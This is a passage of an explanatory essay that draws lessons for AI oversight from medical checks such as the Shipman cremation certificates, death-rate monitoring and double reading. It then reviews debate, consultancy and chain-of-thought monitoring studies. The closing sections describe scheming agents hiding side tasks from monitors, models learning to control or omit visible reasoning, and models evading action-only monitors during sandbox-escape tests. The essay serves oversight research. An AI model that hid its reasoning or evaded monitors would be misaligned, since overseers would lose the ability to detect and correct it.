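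Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews, and ABC News puts the sample at 10% a month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician.

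The rule of three gives the highest plausible error rate when reviewers find no errors. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which the AI issues 500 prescriptions a week and physicians review 50 of them. The last column is based on the assumption that half of all errors leave a trace in what the reviewers see and that the reviewers recognise 60% of those, which means they catch 30% of all errors in the prescriptions they review.

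| Clean reviews | Upper limit if reviewers recognise every error | Upper limit if they recognise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% | 10% |
| First 500 patients | 0.6% | 2% |
| One week's sample of 50 | 6% | 20% |

Evidence from the weekly samples accumulates only while nothing important changes. If the company updates the AI, or the app begins to attract patients with different skin problems, the earlier reviews may no longer apply, and the newest samples are the only direct evidence. Reviewing a random tenth of cases would catch only about a tenth of individual mistakes, as with cervical smears, so it makes sense to review every reported side effect too.

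According to the company, the pilot can move to each new stage only with 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. If a serious reaction occurred in 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500 patients.

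The evidence reviewers can see matters more than any of these numbers. If they have the face scans, they can notice that the AI has mistaken another skin condition for acne, much as a second reader can notice a shadow on a mammogram. If they have only the AI's record of its findings, a note of "moderate acne" will look the same whether it's right or wrong. Even with the scans, they won't know about a pregnancy the patient didn't mention, which matters because doctors advise against some common acne creams during pregnancy. For errors that leave no trace, the upper limit remains 100% however many reviews find no errors.

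A much smaller check could be better at finding those errors. If a dermatologist examined 60 randomly chosen patients in person, took fresh histories and found no errors, the rate of errors that such an examination can reveal would probably be below 5%. That limit is looser than the 0.6% from 500 clean records, but it would cover mistakes that the records can't show.

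## The Shipman cremation certificates and checks on a deceptive doctor

The trainees whose accounts were too reassuring had mostly made honest mistakes, but Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) in Hyde, near Manchester, lied to the doctors who checked him. He killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years, typically by injecting them with an opiate. Many of the families chose cremation, and each cremation required a second doctor to confirm Shipman's account of the death. The judge Janet Smith led the public Shipman Inquiry, whose report *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) explains why that check never stopped him.

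### How the second certificate worked

In Shipman's time, a burial in England needed only one doctor's certificate of the cause of death. Cremation destroys evidence that could otherwise be recovered from a grave, so regulations dating from 1903 added two more checks. The patient's own doctor answered questions about the illness and death on Form B. A second doctor was supposed to look into the death separately and confirm its cause on Form C. The crematorium's medical referee, also a doctor, read both forms and authorised the cremation.

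The second doctor had to state on Form C whether they had examined the body and questioned the first doctor. Four further questions covered other sources, such as a nurse, a relative or someone present at the death. The regulations didn't require a "yes" to any of them. Crematoria printed their own versions of the form, and all the versions the Inquiry saw required the second doctor to examine the body and question the first doctor. Some crematoria also insisted on at least one other source, but the one that served Hyde did not.

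Shipman would call at the second doctor's surgery and give a long, convincing history of the patient's illness and last hours. He seldom brought the medical records and never offered to show them. The second doctor later looked at the body at the funeral director's premises, often seeing Form B for the first time, and signed. The ten Hyde doctors who gave evidence about this had spoken to a nurse or carer in only three cases.

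These doctors were in nearly the same position as a consultant who hears about a patient by telephone. They saw the body but could learn very little from it. A careful examination would have found at most a needle mark, which Shipman could easily have explained, and only a laboratory test would have found the drug. Shipman also chose which doctors to ask, as was normal at the time.

### 160 killings, 160 signatures

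The Shipman Inquiry obtained 292 cremation forms for Shipman's patients. Going by the Inquiry's counts for each doctor, eleven Hyde doctors signed 283 of these forms as the second doctor, including the forms for 160 patients Shipman had killed.

That makes the error-catching rate zero. The sample is biased towards failures, because a completed form exists only if the second doctor agreed to sign, but the bias is probably small. Of the ten doctors who gave evidence, only one, Peter Bennett, reported ever telling Shipman that he wouldn't sign.

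In November 1988 Bennett told Shipman that a sudden death ought to go to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. Shipman replied that he had already spoken to the coroner, who was content for him to certify it. Bennett believed him and signed. The coroner's office kept no record of such conversations, so nobody can now tell whether this one took place. Bennett had spotted the problem, but his objection failed because he relied on Shipman's own answer to it.

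A month later Bennett signed for another of Shipman's patients. According to Form B, she had died of bronchopneumonia at about 4 p.m., but a neighbour had heard her moving about at 3 p.m. and nobody had been nursing her. Pneumonia rarely kills so quickly. The discrepancy was plain from the form, and the Shipman Inquiry concluded that Bennett should have refused to sign, however persuasive Shipman had been. It suggested that Bennett may have been reluctant to challenge Shipman again so soon.

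The medical referees added very little. The two at the local crematorium authorised the cremation of 207 of Shipman's patients, 130 of whom he had killed. Neither referee ever ordered an autopsy or referred a death to the coroner, for Shipman's patients or any other doctor's. One of them said that if a Form B looked incomplete, she assumed the second doctor had made the necessary enquiries. The second doctors assumed that Shipman would not certify a death unless he knew its cause. Three doctors signed the papers for each cremation, but almost everything in them came from Shipman.

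Shipman's extreme case shows that a check can fail for two decades without anyone noticing, but not how often such checks fail with dishonest doctors in general. Shipman is known because he killed so many people and was eventually caught. Nobody knows how many doctors have killed one or two patients undetected, or how many the second certificate deterred. His success also doesn't show that such checks are useless against honest mistakes, which a colleague might well notice while listening to the first doctor's account.

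### What an independent witness could have added

Shipman often wrote on Form B that a relative or neighbour had been present at the death. This reassured the second doctor, and it was safe because the families never saw the form. The Shipman Inquiry compared many of these claims with what the supposed witnesses knew:

- In 1986 he wrote that a patient's granddaughter had been present. She had not, and the death had astonished her.
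- In 1988 he named a sister-in-law who did not exist. A real neighbour had called at the house and found him there with the body.
- In 1997 he named the staff of a residential home. They could have told the second doctor that the patient died immediately after Shipman gave her an injection that he said would "kill or cure" her.

A telephone call to any of these people would probably have exposed the lie. Routine calls would also have made some lies too risky to tell. If Shipman couldn't invent a witness, he would have had to write that the patient died alone, and a second doctor would then have had more reason to suggest reporting the death to the coroner. A penalty for being caught has a similar effect in the models of deceptive agents described earlier.

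The Shipman Inquiry concluded that compulsory questioning of someone other than the first doctor would either have deterred Shipman from killing so many people or exposed him sooner. That seems likely, given how many of his stories would have failed this check, but it is a judgment about what might have happened. He could have adapted by telling relatives and colleagues the same false story.

Some witnesses would also have supported him in good faith. When a patient died in his surgery in 1994, Shipman named the practice nurse as a witness. She would have described a sudden natural death, because he had deceived her. A witness is useful only if they learned something without relying on the person under suspicion. The neighbour who saw a patient doing housework that morning is a better source than a son who heard about the death from Shipman.

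An AI overseer can do the equivalent by checking some of an agent's claims against a source that the agent neither wrote nor chose. If the agent reports that a customer approved a refund, the overseer can ask the customer. Asking a second AI that has read only the agent's report would be more like asking the practice nurse.

### Who was to blame

The Shipman Inquiry criticised six of the ten doctors for signing forms that made no medical sense or for missing patterns that should have worried them. But it doubted that challenging Shipman over those particular forms would have exposed him, because he would probably have claimed, as he did to Bennett, that the coroner had approved. It did not blame any of the doctors individually for failing to question relatives, because very few doctors in the country did so unless the form required it.

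The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, accused all six of signing without questioning the contradictions in Shipman's accounts. According to The Irish Times' *Doctors cleared over Shipman serial deaths*, the council threw out the cases against Bennett and Rajesh Patel because there was too little evidence of serious professional misconduct. The Inquiry had criticised each of them over a single form. In 2005 the council cleared the other four, who had signed 152 of the forms, including 88 for patients whom Shipman had killed.

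The two sets of conclusions are compatible. The Inquiry compared the doctors with a reasonably competent and conscientious GP, and a doctor can fall short of that without committing serious misconduct. Standards were also low across the profession. Most of the Hyde doctors had never thought of Form C as a check on a colleague's honesty, and some considered it mere form-filling. In 1971, a government committee had called the procedure valueless and recommended abolishing it, partly because it thought the risk of secret murder was negligible.

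Nearly every doctor who fills in a cremation certificate is honest, so a second doctor who trusts everyone will almost always be right. Years of signing without incident then make the check seem unnecessary. An organisation that wants its checkers to look for deception probably has to test them with deceptive cases, because ordinary work will provide too few.

### What raised the alarm in 1998

From 1993 the five doctors of the Brooke Practice, across the road from Shipman's surgery, signed his cremation forms in rotation, so each saw only about a fifth of them. The Shipman Inquiry found that different oddities recurred on each doctor's forms. The counts below cover all the forms each doctor signed for Shipman, including any from before 1993.

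| Doctor | Forms signed | Patients Shipman had killed | What recurred on the forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Booth | 41 | 29 | Shipman present at the death |
| Jeremy Dirckze | 44 | 25 | Patient died soon after Shipman's visit, often alone |
| Alastair MacGillivray | 44 | 25 | Patient died alone |
| Rajesh Patel | 29 | 22 | Shipman present, or patient died alone |
| Linda Reynolds | 11 | 11 | Shipman present, or patient died alone |

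Shipman could plausibly explain almost any single death. The patterns were harder to explain, but a doctor had to remember earlier forms to notice them, and nobody put the five doctors' forms together. The partners had also settled on the innocent explanation that Shipman had many elderly patients and preferred to look after them at home.

Reynolds joined the practice in September 1996 after 19 years at another one. Within months she noticed that she was signing far more cremation forms than she used to, and that Shipman was strangely often present when his patients died. Her new partners rarely signed forms for anyone but Shipman, so they had less to compare him with. When she raised the matter in late 1997, they partly reassured her. In February 1998, the funeral director Deborah Bambroffe told Booth that she was worried too. Many of Shipman's patients were elderly women who had died at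 home, sitting in a chair in their day clothes, with no sign of illness.

Reynolds went to the coroner on 24 March. The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) gives the figures she reported. Shipman had asked her practice to countersign 16 cremations in three months. Her own practice, with about three times as many patients, had had 14 deaths of any kind. If both practices had the same underlying death rate, chance would give Shipman's practice this large a share of the 30 deaths about once in 1,200 times. The 16 also undercounts deaths among Shipman's patients, because it leaves out burials, hospital deaths and any cremations that other doctors had countersigned. An unusually elderly patient list could explain some of the gap, so the figures justified an investigation but were not conclusive on their own.

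The investigation failed. The detective in charge didn't understand why the death rates mattered and never asked to see the records behind them. He had a health authority doctor, Alan Banks, review the medical records of 14 of the dead patients, so the check again relied on what Shipman had written. Banks knew and respected Shipman. He noted that Shipman had been there around the time of death in ten of the 14 cases, but he didn't tell the detective. He decided there was no pattern because the suspicious features weren't all present in every case.

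Better evidence was available for a few days, because the bodies of two recent victims were still at funeral directors' premises. The Shipman Inquiry found that Reynolds had told the detective about them. Drug tests would have found morphine, but nobody ordered any, and the police closed the investigation on 17 April. Shipman then killed three more patients. Police arrested him that September after a separate investigation into the death of the last one, Kathleen Grundy.

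By comparing many deaths at once, Reynolds and her colleagues noticed a problem that checks of individual certificates had missed. But their warning saved nobody, because the people who investigated it trusted Shipman's own records.

### Monitoring death rates over time

A statistician could make the comparison that Reynolds made, and update it after every month or year. The difficulty is that if someone keeps checking a doctor's figures, even a perfectly good doctor will eventually look bad by chance. The sequential probability ratio test, which grew out of quality control in wartime factories, allows for this. It works as follows:

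1. Estimate how many deaths, $E$, the doctor would have in each period if the patients died at the same rate as similar patients of other doctors.
2. Choose two hypotheses to compare, for example that the doctor's true rate is normal and that it is double the normal rate.
3. Count the actual deaths, $O$, and work out how much more likely that count is under the second hypothesis. If deaths occur independently at a steady average rate, the ratio of the two probabilities is $2^O e^{-E}$. Its logarithm is $O\ln 2 - E$.
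4. Add this number to a running total.
5. Raise an alarm if the total passes an upper limit, accept the doctor's rate as normal if it passes a lower one, and otherwise keep counting. To hold the chance of each kind of mistake to about 1%, the limits are roughly 4.6 and −4.6.

Suppose 10 of a doctor's patients are expected to die each year, and 20 do. The total rises by 20 × 0.693 − 10, or about 3.9 a year, and passes the limit in the second year. With 15 deaths a year, it rises by only 0.4 a year and takes 12 years to pass the limit. The choice of comparison group matters just as much. If the expected number based on that group is 14 instead of 10, then 20 deaths a year lower the total slightly, and the alarm would probably never sound.

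In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe a related chart called a CUSUM, which plots a running total of this kind and raises an alarm if it crosses a set threshold. In the usual version the total can't fall below zero, so a doctor's good years can't hide a later run of deaths. They report that a version of the method could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, just before he killed the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims, about 150 of whom died after that date. With other data and a different comparison group, the alarm might not have come until 1997, a year before his arrest.

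Even by the earlier date, 64 people had already died. Detection by then was also only theoretical, because nobody collected death rates for individual GPs at the time. When researchers at Imperial College London assembled such data for 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999, 12 of them crossed the alarm threshold, as Spiegelhalter and Best report. One was Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. If the same proportion of the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales had crossed the threshold, investigators would have had to look into about 320 doctors.

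Monitoring became harder in 2004, when British patients began to register with a practice instead of an individual doctor. In 2008, researchers in Scotland simulated 75 average-sized practices over three years, with a murderer in one of them. They chose three years because doctors move, and a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move to evade it. CUSUM charts of deaths outside institutions raised an alarm at least 85% of the time when the murderer killed ten patients a year at home, as Shipman did in mid-career, but only 25% to 44% of the time when the murderer killed five a year in a practice with a fairly low normal death rate. The same charts flagged between 15% and 28% of real Scottish practices.

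An average practice in the simulation had about 16 deaths a year outside institutions. Five murders would raise that to 21, an increase of less than a third, which ordinary variation in a practice with several doctors could easily hide. The 1985 result came from looking back over years of deaths among one doctor's patients, when he was already known to be a murderer. The simulation is a better guide to what routine monitoring could do, and it suggests that a doctor who killed a few patients over a whole career would almost certainly escape notice. Even a successful alarm might come only after 30 deaths.

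Outcome monitoring may suit AI agents better, because a single model can complete thousands of similar tasks in a day, so small increases in the failure rate would show up sooner. It would still need independent evidence of failures and a comparison group that doesn't share the fault. Comparing one copy of a model with other copies would reveal nothing if all misbehaved at the same rate.

### Medical examiners

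The Shipman Inquiry recommended that someone with medical training scrutinise the stated cause of every death and be able to check the main facts with a relative or another person who knew the circumstances. England and Wales eventually adopted a similar system. Since September 2024 the law has required a medical examiner, a senior doctor who did not treat the patient, to review every death that a coroner isn't investigating. The examiner considers the patient's records and the certifying doctor's account, and the family gets a chance to ask questions and raise concerns.

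This corrects several weaknesses that Shipman exploited. The certifying doctor no longer picks a friendly colleague as the checker, burials get the same scrutiny as cremations, and families hear the stated cause of death from someone other than the doctor who certified it. Staff in an examiner's office also see deaths from many practices, as Bambroffe did, so they have a better chance of noticing when one doctor's patients die in unusual ways.

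The records are a weaker safeguard against a dishonest doctor than against a careless one. Shipman falsely suggested in at least one victim's notes that he had called an ambulance. Relatives are more independent, but many had trusted Shipman completely, and people who live alone may see nobody in their last days. Examiners who expect every death to be innocent could also come to treat the conversation with the family as a formality, as an earlier generation did with Form C.

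Counting the certificates that examiners correct or the deaths they refer to coroners would show how much examiners change, but not how many wrongly certified deaths they still approve. A better evaluation would take a random sample of the deaths examiners had approved and, with the families' consent, carry out autopsies with drug tests. The sample would probably contain no murders, because they are so rare, but it would show how often the stated cause of death was wrong. To test whether examiners can detect deception, researchers could give them invented cases in which the doctor's account and the records agree and only the relative's story differs.

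## Experiments in supervising an AI that has seen more

Researchers have used invented cases to test people who supervise AI. The test closest to ordinary medicine comes from Google, whose experimental system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version of AMIE in which a doctor must approve every diagnosis and treatment plan before the patient hears it.

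This "guardrailed" AMIE may question patients but may not give them personal medical advice. A second AI program checks each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, the system writes up the patient's account, any measurements, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews and edits all this, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

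The study used 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. Actors played each case three times, once for guardrailed AMIE, once for a primary care doctor with roughly five years' experience or less, and once for a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions as the AI and wrote the same kind of notes. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and 19 other doctors graded the results before and after editing.

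| Who interviewed the patient | Plans that needed an important edit, in the reviewer's view | Cases in which edits improved the diagnoses | Messages approved, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Early-career doctors | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 58% | 17% | 93% |

The reviewers often edited the AI's work. Their edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The edits also tended to make the AI's choice of tests worse and its follow-up advice better.

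One reason may be that the AI's notes left less to correct. The AI listed the right condition first in 82% of its cases, according to an automated rating, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A reviewer who makes changes equally often in all three groups will spoil more good work in the AI's notes. Some of the apparent harm may also come from the grading. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and they and the graders may have had different ideas of what the notes were for. Vedadi and colleagues also found that reviewers consistently removed details the AI had made up, a useful correction that a grade for diagnosis might not reflect.

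### What the reviewing doctor could see

The reviewers had the full transcript of each interview next to the note. The consultations took place entirely in typed text, so the transcript contained everything the AI had learned from the patient. In one case the AI left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor could catch that mistake only by reading the transcript.

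The closest clinical parallel is therefore a second mammogram reader who can see the first reader's decision. The parallel fails because the AI chose which questions to ask, as an ultrasound operator chooses where to put the probe. On average, the AI covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% for the early-career doctors and 52% for the other human group. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every sign, but reviewers can't tell from the transcript how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient themselves.

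Missing information therefore probably doesn't explain most of the unhelpful edits. The graders thought that the reviewer had too little information to decide in only 7% of the AI's cases, but that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43%. Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study, so the arrangement could still be worthwhile. But this study gives little reason to think that a doctor's approval makes the AI's diagnoses more accurate.

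### AMIE in a real clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a newer version of AMIE with 100 adult patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints.

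A doctor watched each of AMIE's conversations live on a shared screen and could stop it, for example if it seemed likely to lead to harm. No supervisor had to stop one, so by the rule of three, such a supervisor would stop fewer than about 3% of conversations. The supervisors did speak up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come.

The doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary. This reverses the usual problem in AI oversight, because the checker knows more than the AI. It resembles the teaching clinic that Gennis and Gennis studied, but the Boston doctors didn't record a judgment before seeing the patient, so we can't tell from the study how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected by seeing the patient.

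AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but its first choice was right in only 55. Graders who didn't know whether the work was AMIE's or a doctor's rated the diagnoses about equally, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors may have had an advantage in planning, since they had met the patients and knew what the clinic could offer.

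The recorded evidence also didn't always reach the checker in time to be of use. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. When a trainee saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior doctor overseeing the plan.

### Judging a story that only the advisers have read

Other researchers have created an information gap on purpose by giving an adviser a text that the judge can't read. Several of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of reading questions about long texts. The judge sees a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction.

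In consultancy, the judge has a single adviser. The researchers pick one of the two answers at random and tell the adviser to defend it, so half the advisers argue for the wrong answer. The judge questions the adviser for a few rounds and then chooses an answer.

Debate adds a second adviser, who has read the same story and defends the other answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both methods with 19 people from New York University, most of them on its debate team. Their debates worked as follows:

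1. The judge reads the question and gives each answer a probability.
2. The two debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge receives both together, because dishonest debaters often take longer and the delay could give them away.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn. Each reply can be up to 750 characters long and can include up to 250 characters of exact quotation from the story.
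5. The judge either asks for another round or stops.

If the judge ends with probability $p$ on the right answer after asking for $t$ extra rounds, the judge's score is

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who assigns a 90% probability to the right answer scores about −0.15, one who assigns it 50% scores −1, and one who assigns it 10% scores −3.3. Unjustified confidence therefore lowers the score a lot and another round lowers it only a little, but a judge can't keep going until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

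Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The 74% is the average of the rate at which judges accepted right advice and the rate at which they rejected wrong advice. If they accepted 90% of the right advice, for example, they must have rejected 58% of the wrong advice. Their error-catching rate would then be 58%, and their wrongful overruling rate would be 10%.

The remaining errors also had different causes in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. As advisers become more skilful, such omissions by honest debaters should become rarer and concealment by consultants more common.

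*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as advisers and both people and language models as judges. The table compares the two studies.

| Study | Judges | Advisers | Without advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
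| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Language-model judges that could read the story were right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between judges without advice and judges that could read the story, and consultancy closed about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having each model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. In debate, the honest side gained more from the added persuasiveness. In consultancy, a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be correct only half the time.

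The advisers in these experiments were much weaker than current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. In the earlier study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debated so poorly that debate had no advantage over consultancy. The finding about persuasiveness may stay relevant longer, because developers often train models on human approval.

Consultancy is like the trainee's telephone call or, when the adviser is lying, like Shipman's visit to the second doctor. It is a harder test than most calls, because the adviser is wrong half the time and few trainees are wrong that often. It is easier in one respect, because the judge chooses between two written answers and knows that one is right, whereas Bennett had no list of possible explanations that included murder when listening to Shipman.

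Debate is closer to arbitration between two radiologists who disagree, except that the judge never reads the story, whereas an arbitrator can look at the mammogram. The experiments are also designed so that the advisers always disagree and one of them is right. In practice, two copies of an AI might make the same mistake and have nothing to debate, and this design can't measure how often that would happen.

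### Making hidden evidence visible to the judge

Quotations are an important part of both experiments. Khan and colleagues had software mark a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation gives the judge a piece of the original text that doesn't depend on the adviser's honesty, which closes the information gap for that passage at least.

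An adviser can quote a text exactly and still mislead by choosing which passages to quote. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew that the cargo was dangerous. One adviser quotes the captain telling an inquiry, "Nobody told me what was in the crates." The quotation is genuine, but the captain is lying. The judge might never find out in a consultancy, but in a debate the other adviser can quote an earlier scene in which the captain signs for explosives.

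Debate therefore does more than add a second opinion, because it gives someone with full access a reason to find what the first adviser left out. The judge can see very little of the text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the stories averaged 27,700 characters and the two debaters together could quote at most 500 per round, or 1.8%, so after five rounds the judge would have seen no more than about 9% of the story. Debates also quoted only 61% as much text as consultancies, so judges didn't do better in debates because they read more of the story.

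In medicine, the nearest equivalent to a quotation that software can check against the original is an ultrasound operator's saved pictures. A debate would be like having a second operator examine the same patient and save any pictures that contradict the first operator's report. Many clinical observations leave no such record. If a trainee reports that a patient's abdomen is soft, software has no original to check the report against.

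AI agents have an advantage here, because much of what they observe is already text. An agent could quote the exact lines of a file or tool output behind each claim, and separate software could confirm that the quotes match the original. This works only if the original is stored where the agent can't change it. It doesn't help if the file is wrong, or if the agent never opened the file that mattered.

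### When the adviser is usually right

Ordinary use of AI looks more like consultancy than debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But consultancy experiments that assign the AI a wrong answer half the time don't match real use, so *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it chose.

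The value of a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. Suppose an AI adviser answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A second AI argues against each answer, and a judge picks the right side in 84% of these debates, whether the adviser's answer is right or wrong. The judge rejects 42 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 152 of the 950 right ones. Only 22% of the rejected answers are wrong, and replacing every rejected answer would leave 160 errors instead of 50.

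Mammography programmes have the same difficulty, which is why a positive reading leads only to more tests. Similarly, a judge's verdict against a usually reliable AI should probably lead to a closer look at the evidence rather than an automatic reversal. The judge could also consider the AI's track record and overrule it only when very sure. That depends on the judge's confidence being accurate, but the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident when they felt most certain.

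The reviewers of guardrailed AMIE may have had this problem. They had no way to know which notes came from the most accurate interviewer, so they couldn't require stronger reasons before changing those notes.

People can also start with opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single consultant. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. The judges already knew something about the subject, so this differs from a test with a hidden text, but it suggests that one persuasive adviser can leave people worse off than no adviser.

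### A gap in information and a gap in ability

Judges in the hidden-text experiments lack information, like the consultant on the telephone, and quotations help them a great deal. A judge who has every line of a difficult proof but can't follow it lacks ability, like a trainee reading a mammogram. Quotations do little for that judge, who needs someone to break the argument into steps that are easier to check.

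In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones, testing gaps in both information and ability. Some tasks relied on a text hidden from the judge, and others involved mathematics, coding, logic or questions with images. When the researchers randomly chose which answer the consultant argued for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task.

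That result is broad, but a weak baseline makes it look better. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone. Debate did better when the text was hidden from the judge, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge could already see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that earlier studies found smaller gains from debate on these other tasks. Much of debate's success in the early experiments may therefore have come from showing the judge passages of the story.

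Newer work disagrees somewhat about what debate does when the judge is less able. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critic helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in subjects where researchers can check them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed before the debate, and found that people corrected their judgments but weaker models did not. Both findings could be true, because a debate might give a judge better evidence than a single adviser would without getting the judge to abandon a wrong first opinion.

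Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of human judges. If weaker models are worse than people at revising a judgment for good reasons, experiments like this may understate how much debate could help a human overseer. In that case, they would be a better guide to systems in which one AI supervises another.

Two advisers can also try to agree before a judge steps in. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, this is more accurate than debate when the judge is much weaker than the advisers and the advisers' confidence is reasonably accurate. Like the Dutch arbitration panels, the judge rules only on the disputes that remain and never sees a mistake that both advisers share.

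### How oversight changes as the AI gets stronger

A method that works when the overseer is nearly as capable as the AI may fail when the AI is far ahead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of this capability gap.

The Elo rating system, best known from chess, gives a feel for how such a probability might behave. Khan and colleagues used it to rate their debaters. If one side is $d$ points below the other, its expected chance of winning is

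$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

An equal opponent wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

For illustration, suppose that spotting an error is a contest of this kind between the overseer and the AI, that only 40% of the AI's errors leave a trace in what the overseer sees, and that every justified objection succeeds.

| Overseer's rating compared with the AI's | Errors caught if 40% leave a trace | Errors caught if all leave a trace |
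|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 4% | 9% |
| 200 points lower | 10% | 24% |
| Equal | 20% | 50% |

A much weaker overseer catches few errors even with complete evidence, and an equally capable one still catches only a fifth of them if most leave no trace.

Clinical double reading provides almost no data on the upper rows of this table, because even a junior radiologist is a qualified specialist. The medical figures are therefore more useful for judging how much extra evidence helps than for predicting what happens when a decision maker becomes far more capable than every available checker.

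### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Developers now often use one language model to monitor another that is working as an agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

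A monitor that sees only an AI's actions is like a reviewer who sees only which tests and medicines a doctor ordered. A monitor that also reads the AI's reasoning is like a supervisor who hears a trainee think aloud. This monitor has more evidence, but the extra evidence still comes from the AI it is checking, as the supervisor's comes from the trainee.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) used records of agents at work to compare monitors that could see the agents' reasoning with monitors that could not. Access helped when an agent had revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its actions. The paper still mainly uses action-only monitoring, because an agent's reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what is driving its behaviour.

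Evidence published in 2026 made the reasoning look less dependable as a long-term source. In March, though, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. That was reassuring, because poor control makes it harder for a model to keep something out of its reasoning.

By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that became better at predicting text in initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's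 control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

UK AISI found a similar trend when it tested frontier models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to. Some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected.

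Watching only a model's actions isn't a safe alternative. In AISI's tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had. Because the models were told to escape, the tests measure what they can do, not how often they would try it unprompted. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

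Experienced doctors also explain less than trainees do, and may recognise a disease at a glance without listing the signs. A hospital can cope with this because another doctor can examine the patient. An AI overseer could likewise have a second agent search the original files for anything that contradicts the first agent's claims, even if the first agent never wrote down its reasoning.
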